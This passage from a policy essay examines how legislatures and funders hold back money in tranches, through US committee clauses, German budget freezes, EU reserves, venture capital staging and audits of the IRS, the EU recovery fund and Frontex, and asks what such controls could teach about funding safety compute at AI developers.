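GAO (1984) applied this to spending in a letter to a member of the House Appropriations Committee. When Congress votes a lump sum without restrictions, it implicitly allows the agency to shift money between purposes within that sum, which officials call reprogramming. A committee that could block such a shift would be taking back that permission without a new law. Congress may still require the agency to report its plans and wait. Under a 1982 law on military construction, the department reports certain urgent projects to the committees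 and may begin them after 21 days. The committees can approve an earlier start but cannot extend the wait.

GAO was less certain about clauses in which Congress grants a limited sum and lets a committee approve more. One appropriation act from the period capped spending on certain activities unless the Appropriations Committees agreed to a higher amount. GAO found a convincing argument for this clause, since the agency had no authority above the cap that the committees could take away. But it expected legal challenges and advised Congress to use safer methods. A clause that released the last 25 per cent of a budget on a committee's approval would carry the same risk.

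A court case could also leave Congress with less control over spending. In *Alaska Airlines v. Brock*, the Supreme Court removed an invalid veto and kept the rest of the statute, and lower courts have generally done the same since. If a court treated a spending clause this way, the agency might still be allowed to spend the money, but without Congress's check.

Letting Congress's auditor decide would not solve the problem. In *Bowsher v. Synar*, the Court struck down a law under which the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, determined budget cuts that the president had to carry out. Congress can remove the Comptroller General, and the Court held that an officer under congressional control may not execute the laws. A clause that released money only once GAO found a report adequate would probably be struck down for the same reason.

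Congress therefore often leaves the judgement to the executive. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee, its defence bill for 2026 barred any cut in US forces in Korea until the Secretary of Defense certified that the cut was in the national interest. That bill restricted an action, but clauses that restrict money can require the same kind of certification. Congress can later hold the certification against the Secretary, but nobody else has to agree with it when he makes it.

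Even so, the Congressional Research Service (CRS) report *Legislative Vetoes After Chadha* (2005) found that committee vetoes continued after Congress gave up one-house and two-house vetoes. Agencies often seek approval from a committee or subcommittee before they reprogram money, according to CRS's *Committee Controls of Agency Decisions* (2005). GAO explained that an agency may legally ignore such an informal requirement but is unlikely to do so. If it did, Congress could divide the lump sum into narrow lines, which would severely limit the agency's flexibility. The agency also has good reason to accept a committee's refusal because it will need money and goodwill again next year.

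*Chadha* limits how Congress may exercise its powers, so it does not stop a lender or a company's board from reserving a right of consent under a private contract or the company's own rules.

### Germany's simple and qualified freezes

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, routinely lets a committee decide whether to release money. *Haushaltssperren im Recht des Bundes, der Länder und der Kommunen* (Heise, 2018), a legal study of budget freezes, distinguishes two kinds of freeze that parliament can write into the budget, both based on section 22 of the Federal Budget Code.

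With a simple freeze, the budget marks the money as blocked, and the spending ministry needs the finance ministry's consent to use it. The government can therefore lift a freeze that parliament imposed. The freeze still restrains spending somewhat, because the finance ministry did not ask for the money and has its own reasons to save it. The finance ministry can also block spending on its own initiative during the year, under section 41.

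Lifting a qualified freeze requires the Bundestag's consent, which the finance ministry must obtain under section 36 of the Code. The Code reserves qualified freezes for exceptional cases and allows them on both payments and commitment authority, which is permission to sign contracts that will cost money in later years. In practice, the Bundestag leaves the decision on consent to its Budget Committee, as its research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste) explains in *Parlamentarische Beteiligungsrechte im Rahmen der Haushaltsausführung* (2020).

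A note in the 2023 federal budget contains all four parts: a deadline, the evidence required, who decides and the consequence of missing the deadline. The note froze the commitment authority for a building project until the government had reported on the result of the tender, on progress and on whether construction could begin. The government had to report a successful tender as early as possible, and by 31 May 2023 at the latest. The Budget Committee would then decide whether the project should continue. Otherwise, the budget would provide no further money for it.

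Some German lawyers object that only the full Bundestag may approve spending, so a committee cannot lift a freeze. Most think it can, provided that the Bundestag has set the terms precisely enough to leave the committee little discretion. *Maßgabebeschlüsse des Haushaltsausschusses* (2023), by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), reviews the dispute and notes that the Federal Constitutional Court raised no objection to the practice in 2012. One commentator it cites regards the committee's consent as a delayed approval, so the government has nothing to carry out until the committee has agreed. GAO made much the same argument for committee approval above a cap but thought it too risky to rely on, whereas German lawyers broadly accept it.

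The Budget Committee also passes *Maßgabebeschlüsse*, resolutions that ask the government to do something when it carries out the budget. In 2022, for example, the committee asked the government to speed up purchasing for the armed forces. These resolutions do not bind the government, because neither the constitution nor any statute gives the committee a general power to issue orders.

The committee can give a request legal force by having its wording copied into a budget note, which becomes part of the budget that the Bundestag enacts. The note on the building project did this. A note that only refers to a committee resolution is probably not enough. Another note in the same budget required an evaluation of certain measures by the Economic Stabilisation Fund and left the details to a committee resolution. German law requires the budget to be public, but the public could not readily see the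 committee paper, so the research service thinks the note did not make the resolution binding.

The committee can also refuse to lift a qualified freeze until the government meets one of its requests. Without a freeze, it can still recommend less money for the following year, and the Bundestag usually follows its recommendations. But the committee is not allowed to use a freeze to take over the government's work. For example, commentators consider it unlawful to use one to force the government to reorganise itself.

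### The European Union's reserve

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt the EU's annual budget together. They can put some or all of a programme's money in a reserve, a separate part of the budget from which nobody can spend directly. The EU's Financial Regulation allows this when there are serious grounds to doubt that the amount is right or that the Commission, the EU's executive, can spend it soundly. Parliament and the Council can state in the budget what they expect before they will release the money.

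To release money held in the reserve, the Commission must ask Parliament and the Council to transfer it to the programme's own budget line. They normally have six weeks to respond. If neither rejects or amends the request in that time, the transfer counts as approved, so one of them has to act to keep the money on hold.

### Three hard cases

The table shows the four parts for a typical US report clause, the 1982 construction law, the German building project and the EU reserve.

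| Control | Amount on hold | Releasing event | Judge | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US report clause | A percentage of the appropriation | The agency submits the report | None | The money stays on hold and expires |
| US urgent military construction | The whole project | A report, then 21 days | None, though committees can shorten the wait | Without a report, the project cannot start; after a report, it can |
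| German building project, 2023 | The project's commitment authority | Consent after a report on the tender and readiness to build | The Budget Committee | The freeze stays, with no further money in the budget |
| EU reserve | The sum in reserve | Approval of a transfer request | Parliament and the Council | Without a request, the money stays in reserve; after a request, it moves |

The Defense Department might submit its report on time but send only two pages saying the matter is still under study. If the clause requires only "a report", those two pages release the money. Congress can guard against this by listing what the report must contain, such as costs, a timetable and the standards the department has chosen, so that a report without them would not satisfy the law. The list is best placed in the appropriation act itself, where it has the firmest backing from the Antideficiency Act.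 Even there, the department's own lawyers would be the first to judge whether the report was good enough.

The German Budget Committee can refuse consent without proving a breach, so an empty report is much less useful for getting funds released. Whoever controls an AI developer's budget would need either the same freedom to refuse or a very concrete list of what the report must contain. An auditor can check whether a report gives the GPU-hours for every project, but a promise to report on "progress in alignment" is easy to meet with vague reassurances.

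A legislature can also set a condition that nobody can meet. If Congress held back 25 per cent of a programme's money until the department certified that its instruments would never fail, no official could honestly sign. The clause would have all four parts, but in effect it would cap the programme at 75 per cent of its money. A genuine condition therefore needs an event that can happen while the money is still available. Some legislators may prefer an impossible condition, since it lets them cut a programme without openly voting for the cut.

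Conditions that depend partly on luck are harder to classify. The German ministry could run its tender perfectly and still receive no bids. A freeze that depends on bids protects the public from paying for a project that is not ready, but it is an imperfect test of the ministry's effort. A rule that released training compute only after a developer had solved the alignment problem would, for now, amount to a ban on training, whereas the developer could choose to meet a requirement to devote a tenth of its R&D compute to safety.

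When a deadline passes without action, the outcome depends on who failed to act. If the US agency sends no report, its money stays on hold. The German government would likewise have lost further funding for its project if it had stayed silent past 31 May 2023. If the German ministry reports on time but the Budget Committee never decides, the freeze also stays in place. Under the US construction law and the EU reserve, however, the spending can go ahead if the reviewers don't respond.

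If an AI developer's next allocation of compute is released unless an auditor objects in time, the developer gains by sending its records late and in a form that takes weeks to read. If the hold stays until the auditor approves, a slow auditor can leave rented chips idle. A compromise based on the construction law would keep the hold until the developer had filed complete records, then give the auditor a fixed number of days to object before the compute became available.

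## Why releasing money in tranches can change behaviour

The wording of a hold determines who can release the money, but it doesn't stop a recipient from misusing money it already has. A recipient will use that money properly if it expects to lose something later by misusing it. Tranches can create that expectation because the purse-holder still has part of the budget when it checks how the recipient spent the rest.

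### When a recipient complies

Suppose a purse-holder reviews a recipient's spending before it releases each new tranche. The recipient can divert any tranche, meaning that it spends the money on something it prefers to the agreed purpose. If it cares only about its expected gain, it complies when

*g* < *d* × *r* × *V*

where

- *g* is what the recipient gains by diverting the current tranche instead of spending it as agreed
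- *d* is the chance that the purse-holder detects the diversion before the next release
- *r* is the chance that the purse-holder, having detected it, refuses all the remaining tranches
- *V* is what the remaining tranches are worth to the recipient

The right-hand side is what the recipient can expect to lose by diverting funds. The case for copying public budget controls depends on verification (*d*), a willingness to withhold (*r*) and something the recipient wants (*V*). Because these terms are multiplied, even a perfect audit does not deter diversion if the funder never withholds a tranche.

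In a simple example, a budget of 100 is released in four tranches of 25. Each unit released is worth 0.2 to the recipient even when it spends the money as agreed, perhaps because the work brings staff and prestige. Diverting the unit adds 0.4. A tranche is therefore worth 5 to a recipient that complies and 15 to one that diverts, so *g* is 10. The chance of detection is 0.8.

If the chance of refusal after detection is 0.9, diverting a tranche costs the recipient an expected 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the value of the later tranches. That value depends on what the recipient will do later, so the calculation starts with the last tranche. Nothing follows the fourth tranche, so the recipient diverts it and gets 15. Diverting the third would gain 10 but lose an expected 0.72 × 15 = 10.8, so the recipient complies. The third and fourth tranches together are then worth 5 + 15 = 20, so diverting the second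 would cost 14.4. By the same steps, diverting the first would cost 18. Both losses exceed the gain of 10, so the recipient complies on the first two tranches as well.

If the chance of refusal is only 0.5, diverting a tranche costs the recipient 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the expected value of the later tranches. On the third tranche that is 0.4 × 15 = 6, less than the gain of 10, so the recipient diverts. It gets 15 at once and has a 0.6 chance of receiving the fourth tranche, so the last two tranches are worth 15 + 0.6 × 15 = 24. Diverting the second tranche then costs 0.4 × 24 = 9.6, slightly less than 10, so the recipient diverts that too. The last three tranches are therefore worth 15 + 0.6 × 24 = 29.4. Diverting the first would cost 0.4 × 29.4 = 11.76, more than the gain, so the recipient complies on the first tranche alone.

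| Tranche | Value of the rest (refusal 0.9) | Expected cost of diverting | Choice | Value of the rest (refusal 0.5) | Expected cost of diverting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 18 | Comply | 29.4 | 11.76 | Comply |
| Second | 20 | 14.4 | Comply | 24 | 9.6 | Divert |
| Third | 15 | 10.8 | Comply | 15 | 6 | Divert |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | Divert | 0 | 0 | Divert |

The firmer purse-holder pays out 100, of which the recipient spends 75 as agreed. The softer one sometimes refuses to pay, so it pays out 74 on average, of which the recipient spends only 25 as agreed. With these numbers, the recipient complies on the third tranche only if the chance of refusal is above about 0.83, and on the second only if it is above about 0.53. If the chance is below about 0.38, the recipient diverts everything.

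The condition assumes that an honest recipient never loses its money. If honest recipients fail the audit with probability *f*, they can lose money even when they comply, and the condition becomes *g* < (*d* − *f*) × *r* × *V*. With *f* at 0.2 and refusal at 0.9, diverting the third tranche adds an expected cost of only 8.1, so the recipient diverts it. An audit of safety compute could easily fail honest recipients, since the margin of error that Dean and Larsen hope for is larger than the share of compute the audit would have to measure.

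### The last tranche

Making the last tranche small may not solve the last-tranche problem, because it also reduces what the recipient stands to lose by diverting earlier tranches. Suppose the tranches are 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the chance of refusal is 0.9. The last tranche is worth only 6 even to a recipient that diverts it. Diverting the third gains the recipient 8 at an expected cost of 4.3, so it diverts that as well. The same reasoning applies to the second tranche and, narrowly, to the first, where the gain is 16 and the expected cost is 15.7, so the recipient diverts the whole budget.

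The purse-holder could instead make the last tranche impossible to divert, for instance by paying suppliers directly. With four equal tranches, this moves the problem to the third. The last tranche is now worth only 5 to the recipient, so diverting the third costs it 3.6 and gains it 10. In the original example, the recipient behaved well on the third tranche because it expected to divert the fourth.

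A final holdback works better if the recipient may keep the money. Suppose the purse-holder pays a further 14, but only after checking the fourth tranche. If the chance of refusal is 0.9, diverting the fourth tranche now costs the recipient an expected 0.72 × 14 = 10.08, slightly more than it gains. If the chance is 0.5, the payment would have to exceed 25. If the recipient had to spend the holdback on the agreed purpose, the holdback would be a fifth tranche, and the recipient would have no reason to spend it properly.

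A repeated relationship can also give the recipient a reason to comply on the last tranche, at no extra cost. If the chance of refusal is 0.9, another year on the same terms would be worth 30 to the recipient, and it complies on this year's fourth tranche if it thinks the chance of another year is above about 46 per cent. If the chance of refusal is 0.5, that threshold rises to about 73 per cent. The prospect of future funding also helps explain why US agencies honour informal committee requirements. But an AI developer that expects its next training run to make it independent of the purse-holder has no such reason to comply, because the current tranche is already its last.

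### Why refusal is hard to make credible

So far we have treated the chance of refusal as fixed. In practice it depends on what the purse-holder stands to lose by refusing, and that loss often grows as a project goes on.

Suppose a purse-holder is funding a project in four tranches of 25 and discovers a diversion that has cut the value of the finished project to 60. An unfinished project is worth nothing. If the purse-holder finds out after the first tranche, finishing will cost another 75, so it should stop. If it finds out after the second, finishing will cost another 50, so it is better off by 10 if it pays. The whole project will have cost 100, but the first 50 is already spent. A recipient that understands this has little to fear from the second review onwards. Deterrence therefore tends to weaken as the project proceeds, because the purse-holder becomes less likely to refuse payment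 and the recipient has less money left to lose.

Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) modelled this problem as a bank loan in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*. A bank lends one unit of capital to an entrepreneur whose project is either good or poor. A good project finishes after one period, while a poor one needs a second period and a second unit of capital, and returns nothing unless it is finished. The entrepreneur knows which kind she has, but the bank learns this only after lending the first unit.

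Suppose a poor project, once finished, returns 1.5 units on average after the bank's monitoring costs. The bank would have refused to fund it if it had known this at the start, because the project costs 2. But after the first period, stopping would lose 1 and continuing would lose only 0.5, so the bank lends again. It would do so whenever the expected return is between 1 and 2. Entrepreneurs with poor projects foresee this and apply for loans, although they would not have applied if they had expected the bank to stop. The bank could promise in advance never to lend a second time, but both sides would want to drop that promise once the first period was over.

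The model's solution is to divide the capital between banks. If the first bank has only one unit, it must offer a second bank a share of the return to supply the other. The first bank then keeps less of what its monitoring earns, and the second bank cannot see how much monitoring it did, so the first bank monitors less and the expected return falls. If the return falls below 1, say to 0.9, nobody will pay to finish a poor project. The threat to stop becomes credible because the first bank can't finance the project alone, and entrepreneurs with poor projects no longer apply.

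By this reasoning, a funder with plenty of money has trouble enforcing discipline, and Dewatripont and Maskin argue that a central funder that can print money to rescue projects is too liquid to do it well. A funder that cares about the public good has even more trouble, because it also counts the entrepreneur's own benefit from finishing and so has more reason to pay. The threat of prison may not deter entrepreneurs either, because it is not very credible when they are needed to finish the project. An AI developer's board could face the same difficulty if the engineers who broke a spending rule were the only people able to complete the training run.

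The model was partly meant to explain what the Hungarian economist János Kornai called the soft budget constraint, a spending limit that an organisation expects someone else to relax if it overspends. In socialist economies, firms learned that the state would cover their losses and operated with little regard for profit. Most explanations were political, such as a government's wish to avoid unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin accepted that politics mattered but showed that the problem could arise even with a bank interested only in profit. Kornai (2014), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, objected to confining the idea to rescues of loss-making socialist firms. The coercive deficiencies of nineteenth-century Washington fit his wider version well.

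A hard budget constraint can also discourage long projects. When Dewatripont and Maskin add a third kind of project to their model, which is very profitable but takes two periods, small lenders struggle to fund it for the same reason that they refuse to rescue poor projects. Capable entrepreneurs then choose quick, moderately profitable work. With large lenders, they choose the long projects, and in the model those profits outweigh the losses on the poor projects that also get funded. A funder that can always stop paying may therefore push recipients towards whatever shows results before the next review. For safety research, that could mean more tests of the current AI model and less work on problems that take years.

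### When the purse-holder asks for more

The power to refuse can also tempt the purse-holder to misbehave. At each review it can demand something outside the original agreement, and the recipient may have to accept because it cannot finish without the money. Economists call this hold-up. Suppose a recipient can do extra work that costs it 10 and adds 30 to its share of the project's value. It would do the work if it expected to keep the gain. But if it expects the purse-holder to demand 25 of the 30 before releasing the next tranche, it won't start, because it would lose 5 overall.

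In venture capital, where investors fund young and risky firms in return for shares, an investor's power to withhold later tranches depends on the contract. Bienz and Hirsch (2005), in *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts*, distinguish two ways of staging an investment. With round financing, the two sides negotiate each tranche when the firm needs more money, and the investor may decline. With milestone financing, the first contract lists what the firm must achieve, such as a prototype, a number of patents or an amount of revenue. The investor must pay if the firm achieves it, so the founder knows that the investor can't make new demands once the work is done.

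Milestones reduce the investor's flexibility, and they are practical only if both sides can predict how the project will develop. They protect the founder only while the firm meets them. After a missed milestone, the money stops unless the two sides agree on new terms, and renegotiating brings back both hold-up and the temptation to rescue a bad project.

Bienz and Hirsch examined which form investors and founders choose. They drew a random sample of German firms whose investors had received support from KfW, the state development bank, and ended up with 290 firms and 464 investment rounds between 1991 and 2004. They took the terms from contracts and business plans, not surveys. The weaker the founder's expected bargaining position when the next tranche came due, the more the contract settled in advance, up to a limit set by how predictable the project was. This fits the idea that parties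 use milestones to prevent hold-up. But the evidence is about how contracts are written, and it does not show that firms with milestones worked harder or wasted less.

The final holdback that solves the last-tranche problem is especially vulnerable to hold-up, in which the purse-holder withholds money the recipient has earned. Once the work is complete, the purse-holder saves money and loses nothing by refusing the last payment. This makes its threat to withhold payment credible, but it also gives it a reason to find fault with honest work. A final holdback therefore needs clear conditions, and someone who does not gain from refusal should decide whether they have been met.

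### What studies of venture capital have found

Venture capital is the best-studied setting in which private funders release money in stages. In 1995, Gompers studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed firms. He reasoned that founders have more room to misuse money when a firm's assets are intangible or would be worth little in another use, and when its value depends on future growth. If investors stage their funding to control this misuse, they should check on such firms more often.

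Gompers compared how investors staged their funding across industries and found that they monitored firms more often where tangible assets were a smaller share of total assets, research spending was higher, and market value was high relative to the accounting value of assets. Investors concentrated on early-stage and high-technology firms, where outsiders know least about what is happening inside the firm. They also kept the option to stop funding projects that had little chance of going public.

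AI research has most of the features that Gompers associated with frequent checks. But his study found where investors use short stages, not that short stages make founders behave. Investors might also use them with a perfectly honest founder, because they are unsure whether a technology will work and want to learn more before paying for the next step.

In the option-pricing model in Dubil's *The Optimality of Multi-stage Venture Capital Financing*, staging greatly reduces risk for an investor who cannot diversify enough, and only slightly lowers the potential return. This holds even if founders never misuse money, so the popularity of staging is weak evidence that it disciplines them.

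Kaplan and Stromberg (2002) examined 67 investments by 11 venture capital firms. The contracts made more of what the entrepreneur received depend on later events when the risks inside the company were greater, and less when the business was more complex. One possible reason is that a few measurable targets capture less of what matters in a complex business. If so, that would be a warning for anyone who wanted to set numerical targets for alignment research.

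*The causes and consequences of venture capital stage financing* (Tian, 2011) compares investors by their distance from the firms they fund, since distant investors find it harder to visit and see how the money is being used. Distant investors used more rounds, with shorter gaps and smaller sums, as would be expected if staging is a substitute for monitoring. Tian also found that staging made firms more likely to go public, and improved their performance in the year they did so and their survival afterwards, but only when the investor was far away. He used several statistical methods to address the possibility that investors staged different kinds of firm differently.

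Tian's result comes closest to showing that staging improves outcomes, and it changes how to read Gompers. Frequent stages seem to help when the funder has no better way to see what is happening. For a nearby investor, they may add little beyond their drawbacks. *Ethnic Ties in US Venture Capital Stage Financing* lists the drawbacks Tian identified, which include negotiating every round, losing economies of scale by supplying money in small pieces, encouraging founders to think short-term and underfunding firms at the start.

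Founders can also respond to a review by improving their figures instead of their work. Bienz and Hirsch describe a model by Cornelli and Yosha in which the prospect of losing funding leads an entrepreneur to manipulate the information the investor sees. This is easiest when information is soft, meaning hard to verify, as it often is at the firms where staging could help most. In the compliance condition, the threat of refusal then lowers the chance of detection it relies on. A developer could inflate its safety share in the same way, by relabelling projects or choosing convenient sample weeks.

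### Tranches inside one firm

A company can also release its internal budgets in tranches. The compliance condition still applies, but all its terms change when the people who control the money and the people who receive it work for the same company.

In the venture capital case, the founder who misuses the money also loses the next round. But inside a developer, a manager might take chips from a safety team and give them to a training team. If the company then freezes the safety team's next allocation, the manager and the training team lose nothing they wanted. So *V* has to be the value of something that whoever decided on the diversion would miss.

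A developer's refusal to fund the next tranche is also less credible than a venture investor's. The investor can put the remaining money into another firm, whereas the developer owes rent on its chips either way. In the earlier example, the purse-holder stopped after the first tranche because finishing would cost 75 for a project worth 60. Suppose the 75 is rent that the company already owes, and that the chips would earn 30 if it used them to serve customers instead. The real cost of finishing is now 30, so the company finishes. The company is also a single funder with ample capacity and a direct interest in the result, close to the lender that Dewatripont and Maskin thought least able to refuse. A review is more likely to be taken seriously before a large training run starts than halfway through.

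An internal safety team is also exposed to hold-up. Unlike a firm that has met its investor's milestones, it usually has no contract it can enforce in court if management withholds GPU time after it meets its targets. The quarterly reviews that Kahn's sources described at OpenAI were close to round financing, with all the bargaining power on management's side. Written milestones would give a safety team more certainty, but only if the managers who release the compute could not also change the milestones.

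Managers can see far more of their company's work than an outside investor can. Dewatripont and Maskin also assume that information moves more easily within one organisation than between rival lenders. This should make diversion easier to detect, but that helps only if the managers did not order it themselves. If Tian's findings carry over, a manager who can already check the job logs every day gains little from releasing compute in stages. An outside funder, such as an investor who pays a developer in instalments, would gain more, because it sees little between reviews and does not run the training projects that withholding a tranche would interrupt.

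## What conditions and freezes have achieved in public budgets

A threat to stop paying works only if the recipient believes it, so the case for copying budget controls depends on what funders do after a breach. The most useful evidence comes from recipients that broke their conditions while someone still held part of their money. The overall refusal rate is a poor guide, because a strict funder whose recipients all met their conditions would never refuse anyone, and its record would look the same as that of a funder who approved everything.

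### A tax agency that kept passing its reviews

By the late 1990s, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, had spent more than a decade trying to replace its outdated computer systems. To avoid paying for another failure, Congress created a $506 million account that the IRS could not spend from until it had submitted an expenditure plan, as GAO's *Tax Systems Modernization* (2000) explains. Congress still required such plans in 2009 for the programme, which had become known as Business Systems Modernization.

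By 2004, the law set six conditions for the plan. It had to meet OMB's investment rules, comply with the IRS's blueprint for how its systems should fit together, follow the IRS's standard method for managing projects and obey federal purchasing rules. The IRS, the Treasury and OMB all had to approve it, and GAO had to review it. The IRS then sent it to the appropriations committees for approval, although requiring committee approval has been legally doubtful since *Chadha*.

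GAO found that the IRS had met relatively few of the commitments in its first plan, for $35 million. In November 2000, GAO reported that the agency had satisfied only some of the four conditions the appropriations subcommittees had set for an interim plan. Later plans did much better than the projects. GAO followed both in *Tax Systems Modernization* (2001) and in several reports called *Business Systems Modernization*, including those of 2003, 2004 and 2009.

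| Plan | Request | Conditions met | Cost and schedule | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2000 | $200 million | Yes | Five initiatives late or over cost | GAO, January 2001 |
| Fiscal year 2003 | $378 million | Yes | 75% of milestones more than 10% late or over cost | GAO, June 2003 |
| Fiscal year 2004 | $388 million | Yes | New core accounting system 15 months late and almost $74 million over | GAO, November 2004 |
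| Fiscal year 2009 | $222 million | Yes | 10 of 11 milestones within 10% of estimated cost, 9 within 10% of schedule | GAO, March 2009 |

GAO also found the conditions met in the plan of March 2001, as it did in those for 2005 and 2006.

A plan could pass while its projects overran because most of the conditions applied to the plan itself. In 2004, GAO accepted that the plan complied with the agency's blueprint because it set aside money to keep developing and applying the blueprint. GAO also accepted that the plan followed the standard project method, partly because the plan called for maintaining that method. For its March 2004 briefing, GAO did not independently validate the cost estimates or check the agency's account of each project against the project's own records. If an AI developer had to file a plan for safety compute before each release, it could pass a similar review by repeating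 commitments it had failed to meet under the previous plan.

The committees seem to have permanently withheld very little money. By March 2004, Congress had voted about $1.7 billion for the programme and the IRS had received about $1.35 billion. The difference is smaller than the $388 million voted for 2004, so nearly all the money from earlier years had probably been released. Refusing the 2004 plan over one bad project would also have withheld money from the others, because the plan covered 11 projects or project releases.

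OMB was firmer, and it avoided that problem by approving the 2004 plan in parts. In January it agreed to only $246 million of the $388 million until the IRS revised the plan to reflect recent outside reviews. It funded programme-wide work through April instead of November, and it let only two of four ongoing projects continue to their next milestones. The new core accounting system was one of the two it left out. By July, the IRS had raised that system's estimated cost by almost $74 million. It attributed overruns on this and other projects partly to unresolved design, integration and performance problems. OMB may therefore have been right to pause the project, but the pause may also have added to the delay.

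The reviews coincided with changes in how the IRS ran the programme. In 2002, on GAO's advice, the agency postponed five new projects because it had taken on more than it could manage, and it moved some of the money into better management. The following winter it deferred four more releases, discontinued two and cut its request by about $72 million. By then it had carried out 20 of 23 commitments to fix weaknesses that GAO had reported. Mark Everson, the IRS commissioner, told GAO that the agency held an outside rating for software purchasing that no other federal civilian agency had, and that senior executives' focus on GAO's recommendations had been a key factor in earning it.

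Other changes were largely incomplete. In May 2004, the IRS said it had closed almost all of the 48 actions it had drawn up after critical reviews of the programme, but GAO found that it had closed many of them before finishing the work. The IRS reopened the list, merged some items and still had 28 of 38 open at the end of August.

The 2009 figures look far better than those from 2003, but 6 of the 10 milestones that the IRS reported as complete had "conditional exits", which let a project move to its next stage with problems unresolved. GAO warned that managers could use these exits to hide overruns. The programme had also shrunk, which made it easier to run. GAO's *Business Systems Modernization* (2007) lists a request of only $167.3 million for 2007. GAO could have made the same recommendations without a hold. The IRS may have taken them more seriously because GAO's review came before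 the money, but nobody has measured how much difference that made. The modernization also took much longer than early plans called for, and GAO reports that Congress voted about $4.8 billion more for it in 2022.

### Payment by milestone in the European Union

The EU's Recovery and Resilience Facility, created in February 2021 to help member states recover from the pandemic, pays for completed steps instead of plans. By the end of January 2026, the Commission had committed €360 billion in grants and €217 billion in loans, according to The Brussels Times' *EU auditors decry lack of transparency in funding of pandemic recovery fund*. Each country agreed to milestones, such as passing a law, and numerical targets, such as how many buildings to renovate. A country receives each instalment when it has reached the milestones and targets for that stage, whatever the work cost. If it misses one,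 the Commission can suspend part of the instalment and give the country six months to catch up.

This design is much closer to what a purse-holder would want from an AI developer, because payment depends on what the recipient has done. But the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, has criticised it repeatedly. Its 2022 special report found that some milestones were unclear or skipped key stages of the work, and that instalment sizes had been negotiated instead of reflecting the underlying costs. Negotiated instalments could considerably weaken the funder's leverage. Suppose a programme costs €10 million in its first year and €90 million in its second, but the country has negotiated two equal instalments of €50 million. After the first year it has received €40 million more than it has spent, and only €50 million can still be withheld when the expensive work begins.

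A year later, the European Court of Auditors (2023) concluded that milestones and targets helped to measure progress but were of limited use for judging overall performance. The 14 indicators that all countries share did not make up for this, according to Wahl's summary of the report in *ECA*. For instance, counting renovated schools does not show whether their heating bills fell.

Costs are just as hard to see. The auditors' May 2025 review said there was "no information on actual costs", according to The Sofia Globe's *European auditors*. Suppose a government estimates that renovating 1,000 schools will cost €100 million and receives that sum on completion. If the work costs only €70 million, the government has still met the target, and the Commission does not collect the figures that would show the difference. In May 2026, an audit of ten countries again found shortcomings in how governments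 trace the spending and collect cost data, according to Agence Europe's *Transparency and traceability of spending on NextGenerationEU European recovery plan*.

The EU counts outputs but cannot see what they cost. A minimum for safety compute would have the opposite weakness, because whoever controls the budget could count the GPU-hours a developer used on safety but would not know what its researchers had learned.

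Meeting a milestone can also release money that does not reach the people who will use it. Bursa's *ECA Report*, which covers another of the auditors' reports, notes that the EU had paid out 75 per cent of the grants, although much of the money had not reached its final recipients. That total does not show how often the Commission refused payment, because it does not include how many instalments were suspended or eventually paid in full. Both payments and projects ran late during the first three years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU auditors disagree with Commission about absorption of recovery funding*. These delays matter because the fund was meant to speed up a recovery and closes in August 2026. A funder that insists on every milestone near the end may leave no time to use the money.

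The Commission rejects the auditors' overall verdict. Commissioner Raffaele Fitto replied that the facility had sped up vital reforms in employment, education and business, according to Eunews. He may be right, since a government can pass a law fairly quickly if an instalment depends on it. But governments may have planned many of these reforms anyway, and counting milestones does not show which ones the money brought about.

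### The European Parliament's reserve for Frontex

In 2021, the European Parliament used the EU's budget reserve against Frontex, the EU's border and coast guard agency. Frontex faced allegations that it had taken part in violations of migrants' rights, or at least known about them. In April, Parliament postponed deciding whether to approve the agency's 2019 accounts, according to EU Migration Law Blog's *Frontex under the budgetary scrutiny of the European Parliament*. In October it approved them but asked for part of the agency's next budget to be held in reserve.

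The European Parliament agreed to freeze €90 million of the €757.8 million proposed for Frontex in 2022, or about 12 per cent. Riehle's *EP Agrees to Partly Freeze Frontex Budget* lists the conditions. Frontex had to recruit three qualified deputy executive directors and 20 fundamental rights monitors for its border operations. It also had to set up a mechanism for reporting serious incidents at the EU's external borders and a functioning system for monitoring fundamental rights.

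Anyone with the staff list could check whether Frontex had hired 20 monitors. It takes judgement to decide whether a deputy director is "sufficiently qualified" or a monitoring system is "functioning", and a budget authority that wants to release the money can always judge generously. The numerical condition also has limits, because an agency could hire all 20 monitors and then keep them away from the operations that most need watching.

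Because of its timing, withholding €90 million was a milder threat than the sum suggests. If Frontex spent its budget evenly over the calendar year, the other 88 per cent would last until mid-November, so the agency could have left the posts empty for ten months before it ran short.

MEPs passed the budget position containing the reserve by 470 votes to 96, with 125 abstentions, according to IEU Monitoring's *MEPs sign off on the EU Border and Coast Guard Agency's 2019*. This was only Parliament's position for negotiations with the Council, which has an equal say over the budget. It is unclear how much of the reserve remained after those negotiations, when Frontex received the money, or which conditions it had met by then.

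A parliamentary file on Frontex's 2022 accounts, available through Parltrack, records a new executive director and two new deputies over the previous two years. But the old director, Fabrice Leggeri, had resigned, and the EU's anti-fraud office had found that the agency's leadership helped to cover up rights violations. Either would explain the change of managers without any freeze. Parliament was still dissatisfied a year after the vote, and in October 2022 it refused to approve the agency's accounts for 2020. EUobserver's *'Slap in the face': European Parliament refuses to endorse Frontex budget* describes the refusal as a political signal.

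### World Bank loans after broken conditions

The World Bank's structural adjustment loans offer much better evidence on whether funders withhold money when recipients miss conditions, because the Bank made many of these loans and borrowers often broke the terms. The Bank paid governments in tranches in return for economic reforms. During the 1980s and early 1990s, it repeatedly released tranches to Zaire and Senegal although both kept failing to meet their conditions.

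*The Political Economy of Conditionality* examines payments to 97 countries with such loans between 1984 and 2005. It uses macroeconomic figures to measure compliance and United Nations votes to measure how closely a government sided with the United States, the Bank's most powerful member. The Bank enforced its conditions less strictly when a government was closer to the United States.

Earlier critics had blamed the Bank's leniency on its own habits. Its staff were under pressure to lend, sometimes made new loans to protect old ones, and did not want to hurt a poor country by cutting it off. These familiar causes of a soft budget constraint would make the Bank lenient with everyone, while political pressure would make it lenient mainly with countries friendly with a powerful member. The voting data fit the political explanation better, though both could contribute.

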